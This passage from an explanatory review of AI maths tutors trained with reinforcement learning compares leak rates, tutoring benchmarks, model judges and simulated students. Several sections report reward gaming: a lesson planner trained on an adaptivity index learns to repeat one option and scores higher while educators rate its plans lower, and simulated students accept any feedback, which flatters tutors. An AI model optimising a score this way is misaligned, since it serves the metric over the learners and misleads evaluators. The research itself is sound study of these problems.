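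The 27B model improved in different ways. The student's gain on new problems rose from 0.22 to 0.29, and the teaching score rose from 4.20 to 4.50 out of 5, while the student's gain on the tutored problem hardly changed, from 0.44 to 0.46. However, the score for factual correctness and suitable language fell from 4.77 to 4.56, even though one gate penalises errors. The tuned model's private reasoning fell from 427 to about 57 tokens per message, which may have reduced its accuracy. Its correctness scores barely changed in tests on single replies from other tutoring conversations.

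### More questions and less explaining

The reward does not tell the tutor which teaching moves to make, so the researchers looked at which ones training had encouraged. They used TutorMoments, a benchmark that Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, built from real maths tutoring sessions. Experienced teachers marked points where the tutor had to choose between supporting and challenging the student. A model takes over at such a point and writes three messages to a simulated student. Macina, Kapur and Sachan had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort the 27B model's moves in 100 of these situations, using a prompt that simply asked for good tutoring:

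| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking leading questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for an explanation or justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Praising, checking in or confirming | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The leakage gate rewards the drop in explanations and supplied answers. It doesn't by itself explain the increase in requests for justification, because the tutor could also have passed the gate with hints or analogies. When the test hides the tutor's words, an explanation helps only if the student writes it. In one replay, the student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic. The untuned model explained that one sequence kept adding 2 while the other kept multiplying by 2. The tuned model asked what the key difference was, and the student gave that explanation.

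Macina, Kapur and Sachan present this as a strategy that emerged from training alone, but training may have mostly strengthened a suggestion already in the prompt. The prompt used in training stated that students remember best what they choose, work out and put into their own words, and it included an instruction to let the student choose the method and the next step. It did not explicitly mention requests for justification, but it suggested something similar.

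Leading questions remained the most common move, and their share grew by more percentage points than that of any other move in the table. Zhang and colleagues define them as questions that steer the student towards a particular answer without asking for independent reasoning. In another replay, the problem described a sequence that starts 2, 6, with each term three times the one before. The tuned model asked what the second term was, then how the problem said to get from one term to the next, and then what to do to 6. The student correctly answered 18. The tuned model gave away less than the untuned model did in its explanation, but it chose the order of the steps, so the student didn't have to plan a solution.

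### How training removed fading

After training, the 27B model never assigned independent work, the TutorMoments category for stepping back, withholding help or handing the task over to the student. This category is the closest in the benchmark to fading.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan attribute the loss to how short the training task is. Each conversation covers one problem, and the test comes straight afterwards. Leaving a student to work alone may help them do without the tutor three problems later, but the reward is calculated before then. Another question can improve the student's written reasoning before the test, so asking one is the better use of a turn.

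In the researchers' own tests, the tuned model also ended fewer conversations itself, 53% compared with 82% before training, and the others ran to the turn limit. The reward makes individual messages shorter but does not penalise additional ones. A tutor that keeps asking questions until it reaches the turn limit is supporting the student continuously, even if no single message reveals too much.

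In Ai2's summary of its own benchmark, *TutorMoments* (2026), human tutors were much more likely to let students work independently than models that had been told when to help and when to hold back. The models relied more on asking for explanations. Training on single problems therefore seems to have strengthened a tendency that prompted models already have.

To reward fading, the training would have to cover a series of problems and end with a test that the student takes alone. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2026 method that adapts the difficulty of practice problems to the student over time. The method chooses the next problem, but a tutor could learn in a similar way to adjust how much it helps with each one. The simulated student would also have to improve with practice, or reducing the help would only lower its score.

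### Training compared with a better prompt

Macina, Kapur and Sachan also used TutorMoments to compare training with prompting. The plain prompt tells the model to use what it knows about great tutoring. The other prompt states what the benchmark rewards. It explains that tutors should support students who find the material hard and push for rigour when students are ready, for instance by asking them to justify an answer or apply an idea to a new problem. It also names over-help as the most common failure. Each cell gives the score with the plain prompt, then the score with the criteria:

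| Tutor | Scaffolding | Rigour | Avoiding over-help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen 27B | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.81 |
| Eduardo 27B | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.44 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.31 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.85 / 0.94 | 0.40 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 / 0.98 | 0.48 / 0.92 | 0.67 / 0.97 |

With the plain prompt, the tuned 27B model scores highest on scaffolding and avoiding over-help, though its lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash is tiny. When the prompt states the criteria, the commercial models overtake it on rigour and avoiding over-help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.92 on rigour, compared with 0.67 for the tuned model.

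The fairest comparison of training and prompting uses the same base model. The untuned 27B model with the criteria in its prompt scores higher on rigour (0.60) and avoiding over-help (0.81) than the tuned model with the plain prompt (0.44 and 0.76). A few paragraphs of instructions did more than training on these two of the three measures. Combining them worked best, scoring 0.08 higher on scaffolding, 0.07 higher on rigour and 0.05 higher on avoiding over-help than the prompt alone. These differences are small for a test of 100 situations. If half of the situations call for rigour, as in the full benchmark, a difference of 0.07 is only three or four situations.

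Training and prompting also shifted the model's mix of moves in a similar direction. The tuned model with the plain prompt came about as close to the prompted models' average mix as the untuned model did with the criteria in its prompt. Adding the criteria to the tuned model's prompt changed its mix very little, but its rigour score still rose from 0.44 to 0.67. The criteria may have improved the timing of the moves more than they changed how often the model made them.

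The absolute scores are less reliable than the comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 520 situations with a different judge and simulated student, it scored 0.21 on rigour with the plain prompt and 0.83 with the criteria. The prompt had a large effect in both studies, but the plain-prompt score in this one was less than half that in the other.

The criteria prompt has an advantage in this comparison because it describes what the benchmark measures. A student who opens a chat assistant and asks for help with fractions won't supply such a prompt, so training can still be valuable where no developer or teacher has written one. Training also shortens the model's private reasoning. With the plain prompt, the tuned model used about 155 tokens of it per turn, compared with about 970 for the untuned model and 370 for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of that reduction comes directly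 from the length limits in the reward. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 took more than ten seconds on average to complete a reply with the criteria prompt, which is a long wait for a student in the middle of a problem.

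## Measuring answer-giving and scaffolding

Two studies tested the same untuned model as a maths tutor, with the same simulated student and problems from the same collection. One found that the model gave away the solution in 29% of conversations, and the other in 93%. Such a rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test that produced it.

### Three ways to detect a leak

The simplest detector is a program that searches the tutor's messages for the final answer. It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same messages, but it works only for problems with a known answer and can miss an answer in another form, such as "three nines" for 27. It also has to check who gave the answer first, since a tutor that confirms a student's correct answer hasn't leaked it.

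A model judge can instead read the whole dialogue and apply written criteria. In the TutorRL study, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues have the judge decide whether the tutor revealed too much too early. They allow the tutor to explain part of the problem in more detail if the student doesn't understand it. Two judges could easily disagree about when such an explanation becomes a solution.

The third method also uses a judge, but with a stricter rule that counts a hint as a leak if it leaves only trivial work. Eduardo's leakage gate applies such a rule, which Macina, Kapur and Sachan base on research into maths teaching. In that research, "funnelling" means asking questions so narrow that the answer is trivial. Their judge can reject a conversation only if it quotes the message that broke the rule.

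Suppose that in the pencil problem, the student writes that 36 minus 4 is 32. The tutor replies, "A quarter of 36 is 9, so what is 36 minus 9?" The student answers 27, and the tutor confirms that Maya has 27 pencils left. The rules classify this conversation differently:

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The answer appears in any tutor message | Leak | The tutor writes 27 when confirming it |
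| The answer appears in a tutor message before the student gives it | No leak | The student writes 27 first |
| The tutor reveals too much too early | Depends on the judge | The tutor may correct a mistake, but it also does the key step |
| The tutor leaves only trivial work | Leak | The tutor works out the quarter, so only a subtraction remains |

If the tutor had asked about the four friends instead, the conversation would have passed the strict rule, but the crudest search would still have flagged it because the tutor confirmed the answer at the end.

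Leak rates also depend on how a study combines several readings by the same judge. Suppose a judge rejects a borderline conversation 30% of the time. If the judge reads the conversation twice and one rejection is enough to fail it, as for leakage in TutorRL's training, it fails 51% of the time. If the judge has to reject it in at least two of three readings, as in Eduardo's training, it fails about 22% of the time.

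A yes-or-no rule doesn't measure how much help a tutor gives short of the answer. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee and Park, 2026) uses a five-level scale of how directly a reply helps the student complete the task, validated against human ratings. The paper applies the scale to 14,637 replies that language models gave to 203 students on a university AI course. More than 95% of the replies were classed as "Explaining" or "Solving". The level of help added little to predictions of exam results based on the students' earlier achievement and how they conversed, so it can't replace a measure of learning.

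### One untuned model, two leak rates

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found leaks in 29.3% of conversations with the untuned Qwen2.5-7B and in 5% to 25% of those with the versions they had trained with a penalty. Macina, Kapur and Sachan later found leaks in 83% of conversations with TutorRL-7B and 93% with the untuned model. Their 95% confidence intervals are 79–86% and 91–95%, so the choice of test problems can't explain the gap between the studies. The two tests compare as follows:

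| | TutorRL study | Eduardo study | Can it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemma3-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Possibly a large part |
| Leakage rule | Too much too early | Answer, method or key step given before the student gets there | Probably a large part |
| Tutor's prompt | Never reveal the answer | Also let the student choose the method, and reason in private | Possibly some |
| Longest dialogue | 16 messages | 21 messages, 11 of them from the tutor | A small part |
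| Student | Llama-3.1-8B | The same model with a slightly different prompt | Probably little |
| Problems | 500 from BigMath | 494 from BigMath | Probably little |
| Untuned model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No |
| Tuned model | Several penalties | TutorRL-7B, penalty not stated | A small part |

The untuned model is identical in both studies, so the rise of about 64 points in its leak rate must come from the test. For the tuned model, the penalty used in training may also matter. But even the leakiest version trained with a penalty leaked in only 25% of conversations in the first study, almost 58 points below the later figure.

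A rough calculation shows how much the longer dialogues could matter. If each of a tutor's eight messages is equally likely to contain a leak, a rate of 29.3% per conversation means about 4.2% per message. At that per-message rate, about 38% of 11-message conversations would contain a leak. Reaching 93% would require a per-message rate of about 21%, five times as high.

The Eduardo prompt is stricter than TutorRL's, so a model that followed it should leak less. But the prompt also tells the tutor to work out the student's mistake in private reasoning. Neither the untuned model nor TutorRL-7B produced any private reasoning in the tests that recorded it, so they may have done this work in messages the student could read. TutorRL-7B had also been trained with a different prompt.

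The most likely main causes are therefore the rule and the judge. The stricter rule counts many explanations as leaks that the earlier one allows. But the strict test still found leaks in only 9% of conversations with an untuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 7% of those with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The small models also did badly on a separate teaching scale. The untuned small model scored 1.92 out of 5 and TutorRL-7B scored 2.26, where a 2 describes a tutor that reveals the answer or walks the student through most of the solution after brief guidance. The small models may therefore have been telling students a great deal, not just asking questions that were slightly too narrow. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sets of ratings, so they don't confirm each other independently.

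The best way to separate the causes would be to have both judges apply both rules to all the saved conversations from both studies. Neither study reports doing this, and until someone does, leak rates are comparable only within a study. The tuned model leaked less than the untuned one in both studies, but the size of the reduction differed. Training with a penalty removed between a seventh and four-fifths of the leaks in the first study, and about a ninth in the second.

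### MathTutorBench and its reward model

Benchmarks make models easier to compare by giving them all the same tasks and scoring their answers in the same way. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) uses seven tasks to test three skills. For maths expertise, the model solves word problems and breaks solutions into guiding questions. For understanding students, it judges whether a solution is correct, finds the first mistake, and works out the right answer after reading a dialogue that contains a wrong one. For teaching, it writes the tutor's next message, once with a simple prompt and once with detailed teaching instructions.

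The first five tasks have reference answers, but there is no single correct next message. The researchers therefore trained a reward model, a small model that gives each message a score for teaching quality. It learned from pairs of messages by reducing this loss:

loss = −ln σ(score of preferred message − score of rejected message − margin)

The function σ is the same as in direct preference optimisation. The margin can reflect how much better the preferred message is. If the preferred message scores 2, the other scores 0.5 and the margin is 0, the loss is −ln σ(1.5), or about 0.20. With a margin of 1, the loss rises to −ln σ(0.5), or about 0.47, so training pushes the scores further apart.

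The training pairs come from three sources:

| Source | Pairs | Preferred message | Rejected message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 22,753 | A guiding question | The matching solution steps |
| MathDial | 3,615 | A teacher's question from early in the dialogue | The reference solution |
| MRBench | 4,521 | A reply that meets more teaching criteria | A reply that meets fewer |

In about 85% of these pairs, the rejected message comes from a worked solution, so the reward model is trained far more to tell questions from solutions than to tell well-aimed questions from poor ones. For the pencil problem, it would learn to prefer "What is a quarter of 36?" to "36 ÷ 4 = 9", whether or not the student's difficulty was with quarters. But the model did learn more than this contrast. In a test on 482 pairs, it distinguished novices' replies to real students from expert teachers' revisions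 of those replies with high accuracy.

Papers often report results on the benchmark as a win rate, the share of cases in which the model's message scores higher than a human teacher's. In the Eduardo study, the untuned Qwen3-14B beat MathDial's teachers 70% of the time, even though it gave away the solution in 98% of its own conversations. The win rate covers one message partway through a dialogue that a teacher had led until then, whereas the leak rate covers whole dialogues that the model led. A good score for one message is therefore weak evidence that a tutor will withhold the solution throughout a conversation.

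### Separate criteria for each quality

A single score can't show whether a tutor failed to find the mistake or found it and then gave away the answer. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, propose eight separate criteria, which human annotators applied to replies to make the MRBench dataset. The criteria are whether the tutor:

- recognises that there is a mistake
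- locates it
- avoids revealing the answer
- gives useful guidance
- makes clear what the student can do next
- is coherent
- has a suitable tone
- sounds human

In a later competition, the BEA 2025 shared task, research teams built systems to assess tutors' replies automatically. Adak and colleagues conclude from it that automatic assessment of teaching is still imperfect. They also report that model judges do not reproduce human ratings on every criterion in the taxonomy.

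Some criteria apply only in certain situations, since a tutor can't locate a mistake that the student hasn't made. In *EduFair-Bench* (2026), which tests whether tutors treat students from different backgrounds fairly, the judge first decides whether the student's last message contains a mistake. Two of the measures count only when there is a mistake.

*TutorBench* (2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, gives each example its own list of criteria, and a model judge checks the reply against that list. The criteria can therefore address a particular student's misconception, but whoever writes them has to decide in advance what a good reply contains.

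### TutorMoments and its 13 moves

Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for favouring one side of the assistance dilemma. A test that always rewards withholding the answer, or always rewards scaffolding, doesn't account for whether the student needed that help. In TutorMoments, teachers judge which behaviour is appropriate in each situation.

The released data include 462 transcripts of tutoring sessions with 198 students in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked 1,536 key moments and described each one in their own words. By majority vote, 738 of these moments called for scaffolding and 260 for rigour, meaning a greater challenge. The benchmark uses all 260 rigour moments and a random sample of 260 scaffolding moments.

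After the tested model has written its three messages, a language model describes what the tutor did. It then splits the description into short statements, for example that the tutor asked for a reason, and uses them to decide whether the tutor scaffolded, pushed for rigour or over-helped. The three scores are:

- Scaffolding: the share of scaffolding moments in which the tutor scaffolds without over-helping
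- Rigour: the share of rigour moments in which the tutor pushes for rigour without over-helping
- Avoiding over-help: the share of all moments in which the tutor doesn't over-help

A tutor loses no points for scaffolding in one message and pushing for rigour in the next, so it could score highly on both by always doing both, without adapting to the student. Zhang and colleagues add further metrics to address this.

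A separate classification sorts what tutors do into 13 moves:

| Direction | Moves |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Asking leading questions; breaking the problem into steps; explaining or solving together; using another representation or an analogy; giving hints or reminders; supplying answers or steps |
| Rigour | Asking for an explanation or justification; stepping back so the student works alone; making the task harder; asking students to check their own work |
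| Neutral | Praising, checking in or confirming; moving to a new problem or topic |
| Other | Handling logistics or off-task talk |

The table sorts moves by whether they make a task easier or more demanding, not by whether they are good teaching, so supplying the answer counts as scaffolding here. Counting moves can show that training changed the moves a tutor tends to make, but not that the new moves suit the student.

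### Human tutors are a weak standard

The tutors in the TutorMoments transcripts were trained volunteers and college students on a work-study programme. Macina, Kapur and Sachan report that these tutors spent about 29% of their moves telling students answers or solving problems with them. The untuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a plain prompt, spent a similar share, 34%, on these moves. After Eduardo's training, its share fell to 6%.

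A model that matched these tutors would therefore tell students a lot. Beating the tutors isn't a demanding standard either, although students may have needed some of what they were told. Win rates against MathDial's teachers call for the same caution, because those teachers often wrote only a short request to try again. The tuned 27-billion-parameter model beat them 89% of the time, but the untuned model already beat them 82% of the time.

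Teachers' judgments of what a moment called for are a better standard, but teachers don't always agree. Where several teachers judged the same moment, they all agreed on whether it suited scaffolding in 68% of cases and on whether it suited rigour in 63%. Ai2 uses the majority view, so if two of three teachers call for rigour, a tutor that follows the third teacher's advice loses the point.

### How far model judges agree with people

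Studies report agreement between model judges and people in several ways, including Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *SocraticRepair* (2026), which covers a tutor for debugging programs, one computer science undergraduate rated 40 of the tutor's messages for comparison with a model judge.

For yes-or-no labels, the F1 score combines the share of the judge's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases the judge finds. A score of 1 is perfect. *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) uses F1 to compare GPT-5.4's labels of tutor moves with those of three doctoral students who had tutored maths. Zhang and colleagues use it to compare Claude Opus 4.8's labels with teachers' descriptions.

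Spearman's correlation (ρ) measures how similarly two raters rank replies, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people who averaged almost three years of maths tutoring experience rated replies that a model had also rated. Gai and colleagues compared their judge with three teaching assistants.

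| Study | Quality rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *SocraticRepair* | Giving the solution too early | κ = 0.83 |
| *SocraticRepair* | Adapting feedback to the student | κ = 0.66 |
| *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* | Scaffolding after a struggle | F1 = 0.83 |
| *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* | Pushing for rigour | F1 = 0.67 |
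| Zhang and colleagues | Scaffolding | F1 = 0.93 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pushing for rigour | F1 = 0.64 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Over-help that at least one teacher noted | F1 = 0.70 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Over-help that at least two teachers noted | F1 = 0.50 |
| *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* | Caring | ρ = 0.79 |
| *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* | Usefulness | ρ = 0.54 |
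| Gai and colleagues | Overall quality | ρ = 0.57 |

The three statistics aren't interchangeable, but the pattern within each study is similar. Judges agree with people most about features visible in the tutor's words, such as a disclosed solution or a caring tone. They agree less about whether the help was useful, suited the student or went too far, because that also depends on what the student needed.

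The high agreement on disclosed solutions was measured on a random sample of only 40 messages, with one rater. By contrast, Kadir's model judges missed most of the leaks that human raters found. Kadir's students were trying to extract answers, which may have made the leaks harder to spot.

The teaching assistants in Gai and colleagues' study rated 200 replies. Their agreement on overall quality was only fair (κ = 0.32), largely because they gave most replies nearly full marks on several criteria. They agreed more on criteria where scores varied more, such as whether the student could act on the reply (0.71). Leakage wasn't one of the criteria they rated, so the correlation of 0.57 is weak evidence of whether the judge can detect leaks.

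The assistants and the judge mostly agreed on which tutor was worst, but not on how bad it was. For the tutor that couldn't see the learner's explanation, the assistants gave an average of 3.92 out of 5 and the judge gave 2.82. This suggests that a judge is more reliable for ranking clearly different tutors than for measuring how good one is.

### The choice of judge can change the result

The detection of over-help depends especially on which model is the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 found 68% of the moments in which at least one teacher noted over-help, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36%. Zhang and colleagues developed their instructions with a Claude model, so the comparison favours Claude.

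A judge that misses over-help can raise all three TutorMoments scores, because scaffolding and pushes for rigour count only if the tutor doesn't also over-help. Claude Opus 4.8's plain-prompt score for rigour was more than twice as high in the Eduardo study, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, as in the benchmark's own tests. Missed over-help may partly explain the difference, but the two tests also used different simulated students. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how well this version of Gemini agrees with teachers.

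Judges may also prefer replies from their own model. Zhang and colleagues warn of this, and Macina, Kapur and Sachan mark Gemini 3.1 Pro's teaching scores as self-judged. TutorMoments also gives the judge the teachers' view of whether the moment called for scaffolding or rigour. This may help the judge understand the situation, but it could also bias the judge towards finding that move in the reply.

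Students' ratings avoid the problems of model judges, but they measure perceived helpfulness, which a tutor can achieve by giving answers. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) evaluates an AI programming tutor partly by what students do with its feedback, and compares the results with students' own ratings. The highest rating means the feedback was helpful and the student fixed everything, so a tutor that supplied the corrected code could earn it. Ratings were optional and covered only about 38% of the sampled submissions. The study explicitly does not treat perceived helpfulness as evidence of learning.

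### A minimum set of measures

Adak and colleagues rank evidence by the strongest claim it supports about learners. From weakest to strongest, their five levels are the quality of a component or single reply, teaching quality, the learner's behaviour or success on a task, measured learning in people, and learning that lasts or transfers to new material. A careful study of teaching quality can still be better research than a poor trial with students, even though it supports a lower-ranked claim. Of the 88 studies they coded, 61 reached only the first or second level.

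A developer who wants to show that training improved a tutor needs several measures, because each supports a different claim:

| Measure | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Leak rates under a final-answer rule and a key-step rule, for the tuned and untuned models with the same prompt | Training made the tutor give away fewer solutions |
| Factual accuracy, and a simulated student's success on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden | The tutor did not reduce leaks by sending false or useless messages |
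| Scores in moments that teachers marked as calling for support or challenge | The tutor's help suits the situation |
| Agreement between the judge and several people on the tutor's own conversations, alongside the people's agreement with one another | The judge's scores are a reasonable substitute for human ratings |
| A test that real learners take without the tutor | People learned from the tutor |

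The first two measures should be used together, because a tutor that only asks "What is the next step?" would do well on the first. People checking their agreement with the judge should read a random sample that includes conversations it passed. If they read only those it flagged, they will find its false alarms but none of the leaks it missed.

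## When teaching scores and simulated students mislead the training

A measure that describes existing tutors well can still be a bad target for training, because training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score. A behaviour can raise the score without helping students if the score leaves out something that good teaching needs, or if the simulated student responds to the tutor in ways that real students don't.

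### A score for separate teaching decisions

*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) introduces the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index, a score for how well a lesson plan suits a particular learner. The tutor reads a short description of the learner and plans five activities. For each activity, it picks one of four options for each of five features: the complexity of the content, the kind of thinking required, the amount of support, how the learner takes part, and the approach to the subject. The tutor also describes each choice in a few words, but these descriptions don't affect the index.

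A plan contains 25 choices. Each gets a score between −1 and +1 from tables that the researchers drew up in advance from theories of learning. The scores depend on the learner's situation, such as what they already know and how far they have progressed. The index is the average of the 25 scores.

Suppose the learner is building skill with fractions of an amount and the goal is to apply it. The tables give these scores for the kind of thinking:

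| Option | Score for this stage of learning | Score for this goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a mental picture of the idea | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Practise repeatedly | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Use the idea in a new context | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.25 |
| Connect it to other ideas | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

A teacher might ask the learner to draw a quarter of 36 pencils, practise twice, solve a word problem, and then relate fractions to division. This sequence would average 0.30, while five rounds of practice would average 0.75.

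The same thing happens with any table of scores. For one type of decision across the five activities, the average is

average = (s(a₁) + s(a₂) + s(a₃) + s(a₄) + s(a₅)) ÷ 5,

where a₁ to a₅ are the choices and s is the score of a choice for this learner. No term depends on the other choices, and s stays the same from the first activity to the last. Each term is highest when the tutor picks the best-scoring option, so the average is highest when the tutor picks that option five times. Unless two options tie, every other plan scores lower. More accurate tables might change which option the best plan repeats, but the best plan would still be repetitive. The formula assumes that the learner is no different after four activities than before the first.

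### Higher scores and lower ratings

The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write plans for 2,000 invented learners. They chose the 30 lowest-scoring plans for correction and kept the 8 highest-scoring ones as controls. Because they could not retrain Gemini, they fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 589 cases, including those 30. Each training example showed the best-scoring option for every decision.

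Thirty-one educators, all graduate students with an earlier degree in education, then rated the plans twice, several weeks apart. In the second round, the tuned model's plans replaced the 30 low-scoring ones. The educators didn't know about the index or which plans had changed.

| Plans | Index, first round | Index, second round | Rating out of 5, first round | Rating out of 5, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
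| 30 replaced plans | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unchanged plans | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The educators gave the unchanged plans nearly the same ratings as before, so they had not simply become stricter. All the new plans repeated the same five choices in every activity. The untuned Qwen model scored +0.06 on the same 30 cases and varied its choices about as much as Gemini, so the change of model explains neither the higher index nor the repetition. No educator rated the untuned Qwen's plans, so the change of model might explain part of the fall in ratings.

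The descriptions also got worse. The training examples used 100 stock phrases that did not refer to any particular learner, and the tuned model copied them almost word for word. The share of words in the descriptions that also appeared in the account of the learner fell from 21% in the original plans to 3% in the new ones.

When educators named the weakest aspect of a new plan, about a fifth to a quarter of their comments mentioned repetition. Those who mentioned it gave an average rating of 2.2. The others gave 3.2, which is still more than a point below the original ratings. Some of them may have disliked the repetition without mentioning it, but the generic descriptions probably account for part of the drop in ratings.

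Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a valid measure can be harmful as a training target. Their argument about averages supports this, but the ratings don't show that their index was valid. Before any training, educators rated the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring plans about equally. Because 90% of the original ratings were a 4 or 5, a relationship with the index would have been hard to detect even if it existed.

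### Unseen learners and partial remedies

The tuned model also planned lessons for 200 learners it had not seen in training. Every plan was fully repetitive and assigned repeated practice. The model no longer adapted this choice to what learners knew or how far they had progressed, and its score on that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04. The average index still rose, from 0.30 for the untuned model to 0.42, because gains on the other four decisions more than made up for the drop.

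The test materials may be partly responsible. The right kind of thinking depends on the learner's stage, which the descriptions barely conveyed. Neither model could reliably identify the stage, nor could a simple program based on the words used.

In one of two remedies they tried, the researchers trained four more models, each on examples that corrected one type of decision and left the other four unchanged. These models kept some variety, but the best of them reached an index of only 0.25 on the training cases, compared with 0.40 for the fully corrected model and about 0.19 for the untuned one. The researchers take this to suggest that a high index requires repetition, but a model trained to correct only one of five decisions would probably gain less anyway.

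They also rescored the existing plans, assuming that the learner progresses from one activity to the next. Repetition was then rarely the best plan, and the new plans' lead over the originals shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. The lead ranged from −0.02 to 0.15 when they assumed faster or slower progress. The score still didn't clearly favour the plans that educators preferred. Nobody has trained a model on the revised score, so it's unknown whether educators would like the resulting plans.

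The researchers recommend that developers work out what would earn a perfect score before they train on that score. They also suggest scoring variation, progression and fading across the whole sequence.

These results may not carry over fully to tutoring dialogues. The researchers argue that the rubrics used to train tutors have the same form as their index. This is most plausible for methods that score each reply separately, unlike TutorRL and Eduardo, which score whole dialogues. Even when replies are scored separately, a judge that reads the conversation so far can detect a repeated question. The researchers also trained their model to imitate examples with perfect scores, while reinforcement learning would have to find such examples by trial and error and might not reach a perfect score. It can get close, though, since TutorRL's tutor gave away most solutions when nothing penalised it.

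### How simulated students compare with real ones

Scoring whole dialogues makes the result depend on the simulated student. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated students with real ones, using online chats between human tutors and middle-school students working on maths problems. They gave each model a chat up to just before a student's message, then compared the model's message with the student's.

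They tested GPT-4.1 with a short prompt adapted from the TutorRL study, and again with a summary of how the student behaved in that very chat. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on real students' messages and then applied DPO. A score of 1 would be a perfect match on each of their seven measures:

| Measure | GPT-4.1, short prompt | GPT-4.1, summary of the student | Tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
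| Same type of message, such as an answer or a question | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Right or wrong when the student was | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Same error when the student was wrong | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Similar change in estimated knowledge | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Similar meaning | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Similar wording | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Fits the tutor's actual next message | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

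The small tuned model was closer to real students on most measures, even when GPT-4.1 had the summary. GPT-4.1 matched the students slightly better on correctness, but mainly because both usually answered correctly. Overall, prompted models gave right answers and asked for information too often, and they seldom sent messages that only acknowledged the tutor or went off topic.

Real students wrote about four words per message, while one prompted model wrote eleven and the tuned Llama wrote two. When a tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", while a prompted model wrote a full sentence thanking the tutor and naming the option. The tuned models wrote more naturally but in much the same way for every student, whereas some real students were talkative and others sounded helpless.

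Three people who had taught or tutored maths checked a sample and found a similar pattern. They judged that the tuned model made the student's error in 6% of the relevant cases, and that GPT-4.1 with the short prompt did so in 4%.

The simulated errors may have been realistic despite the low error scores. A different student might well have made them, and nobody can predict exactly what a particular student will write next. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that the highest achievable score is unknown. They tested only one message at a time, so their results don't show how a simulated student would respond to a different tutor over a whole conversation, which is what reinforcement learning relies on.

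### Five faults that flatter a tutor

Adak and colleagues describe five recurring faults in simulated students and the way researchers use them. Each can make a tutor look better than it is:

| Fault | Example with the pencil problem | Why the tutor looks better |
|---|---|---|
| Feigned confusion | The student says 32 but corrects it as soon as the tutor objects | Any objection seems to work as well as a diagnosis |
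| Hidden competence | A student who is supposed to confuse a quarter with four divides 36 by 4 unprompted | The tutor gets credit for something the model could already do |
| Leaked profile | The student's profile mentions a liking for pictures, so it succeeds whenever the tutor mentions one | Matching the profile looks like effective personal teaching |
| Judge and student with shared biases | Closely related models play the student and judge the tutor | The tutor can do well by suiting that family of models |
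| Unrealistic learning | The student masters fractions after one hint | One exchange seems to replace a lot of practice |

*Feigned confusion* is the easiest to test, because a tutor can deliberately give irrelevant feedback. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) asked seven language models to play students who had given a wrong answer. Each model then received one of three kinds of feedback. For the pencil problem, targeted feedback would explain that a quarter is one of four equal parts. Misdirected feedback would address a different mistake, such as miscounting the boxes. Generic feedback would only say that 32 is wrong.

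The following results for arithmetic problems show how often four of the models switched to the correct answer:

| Model playing the student | Targeted feedback | Misdirected feedback | Generic feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% |

A tutor trained with one of these simulated students would earn hardly any more reward for identifying the student's actual mistake than for naming the wrong one. This could explain why TutorRL's tutors did not get better at locating mistakes, but nobody has tested this explanation.

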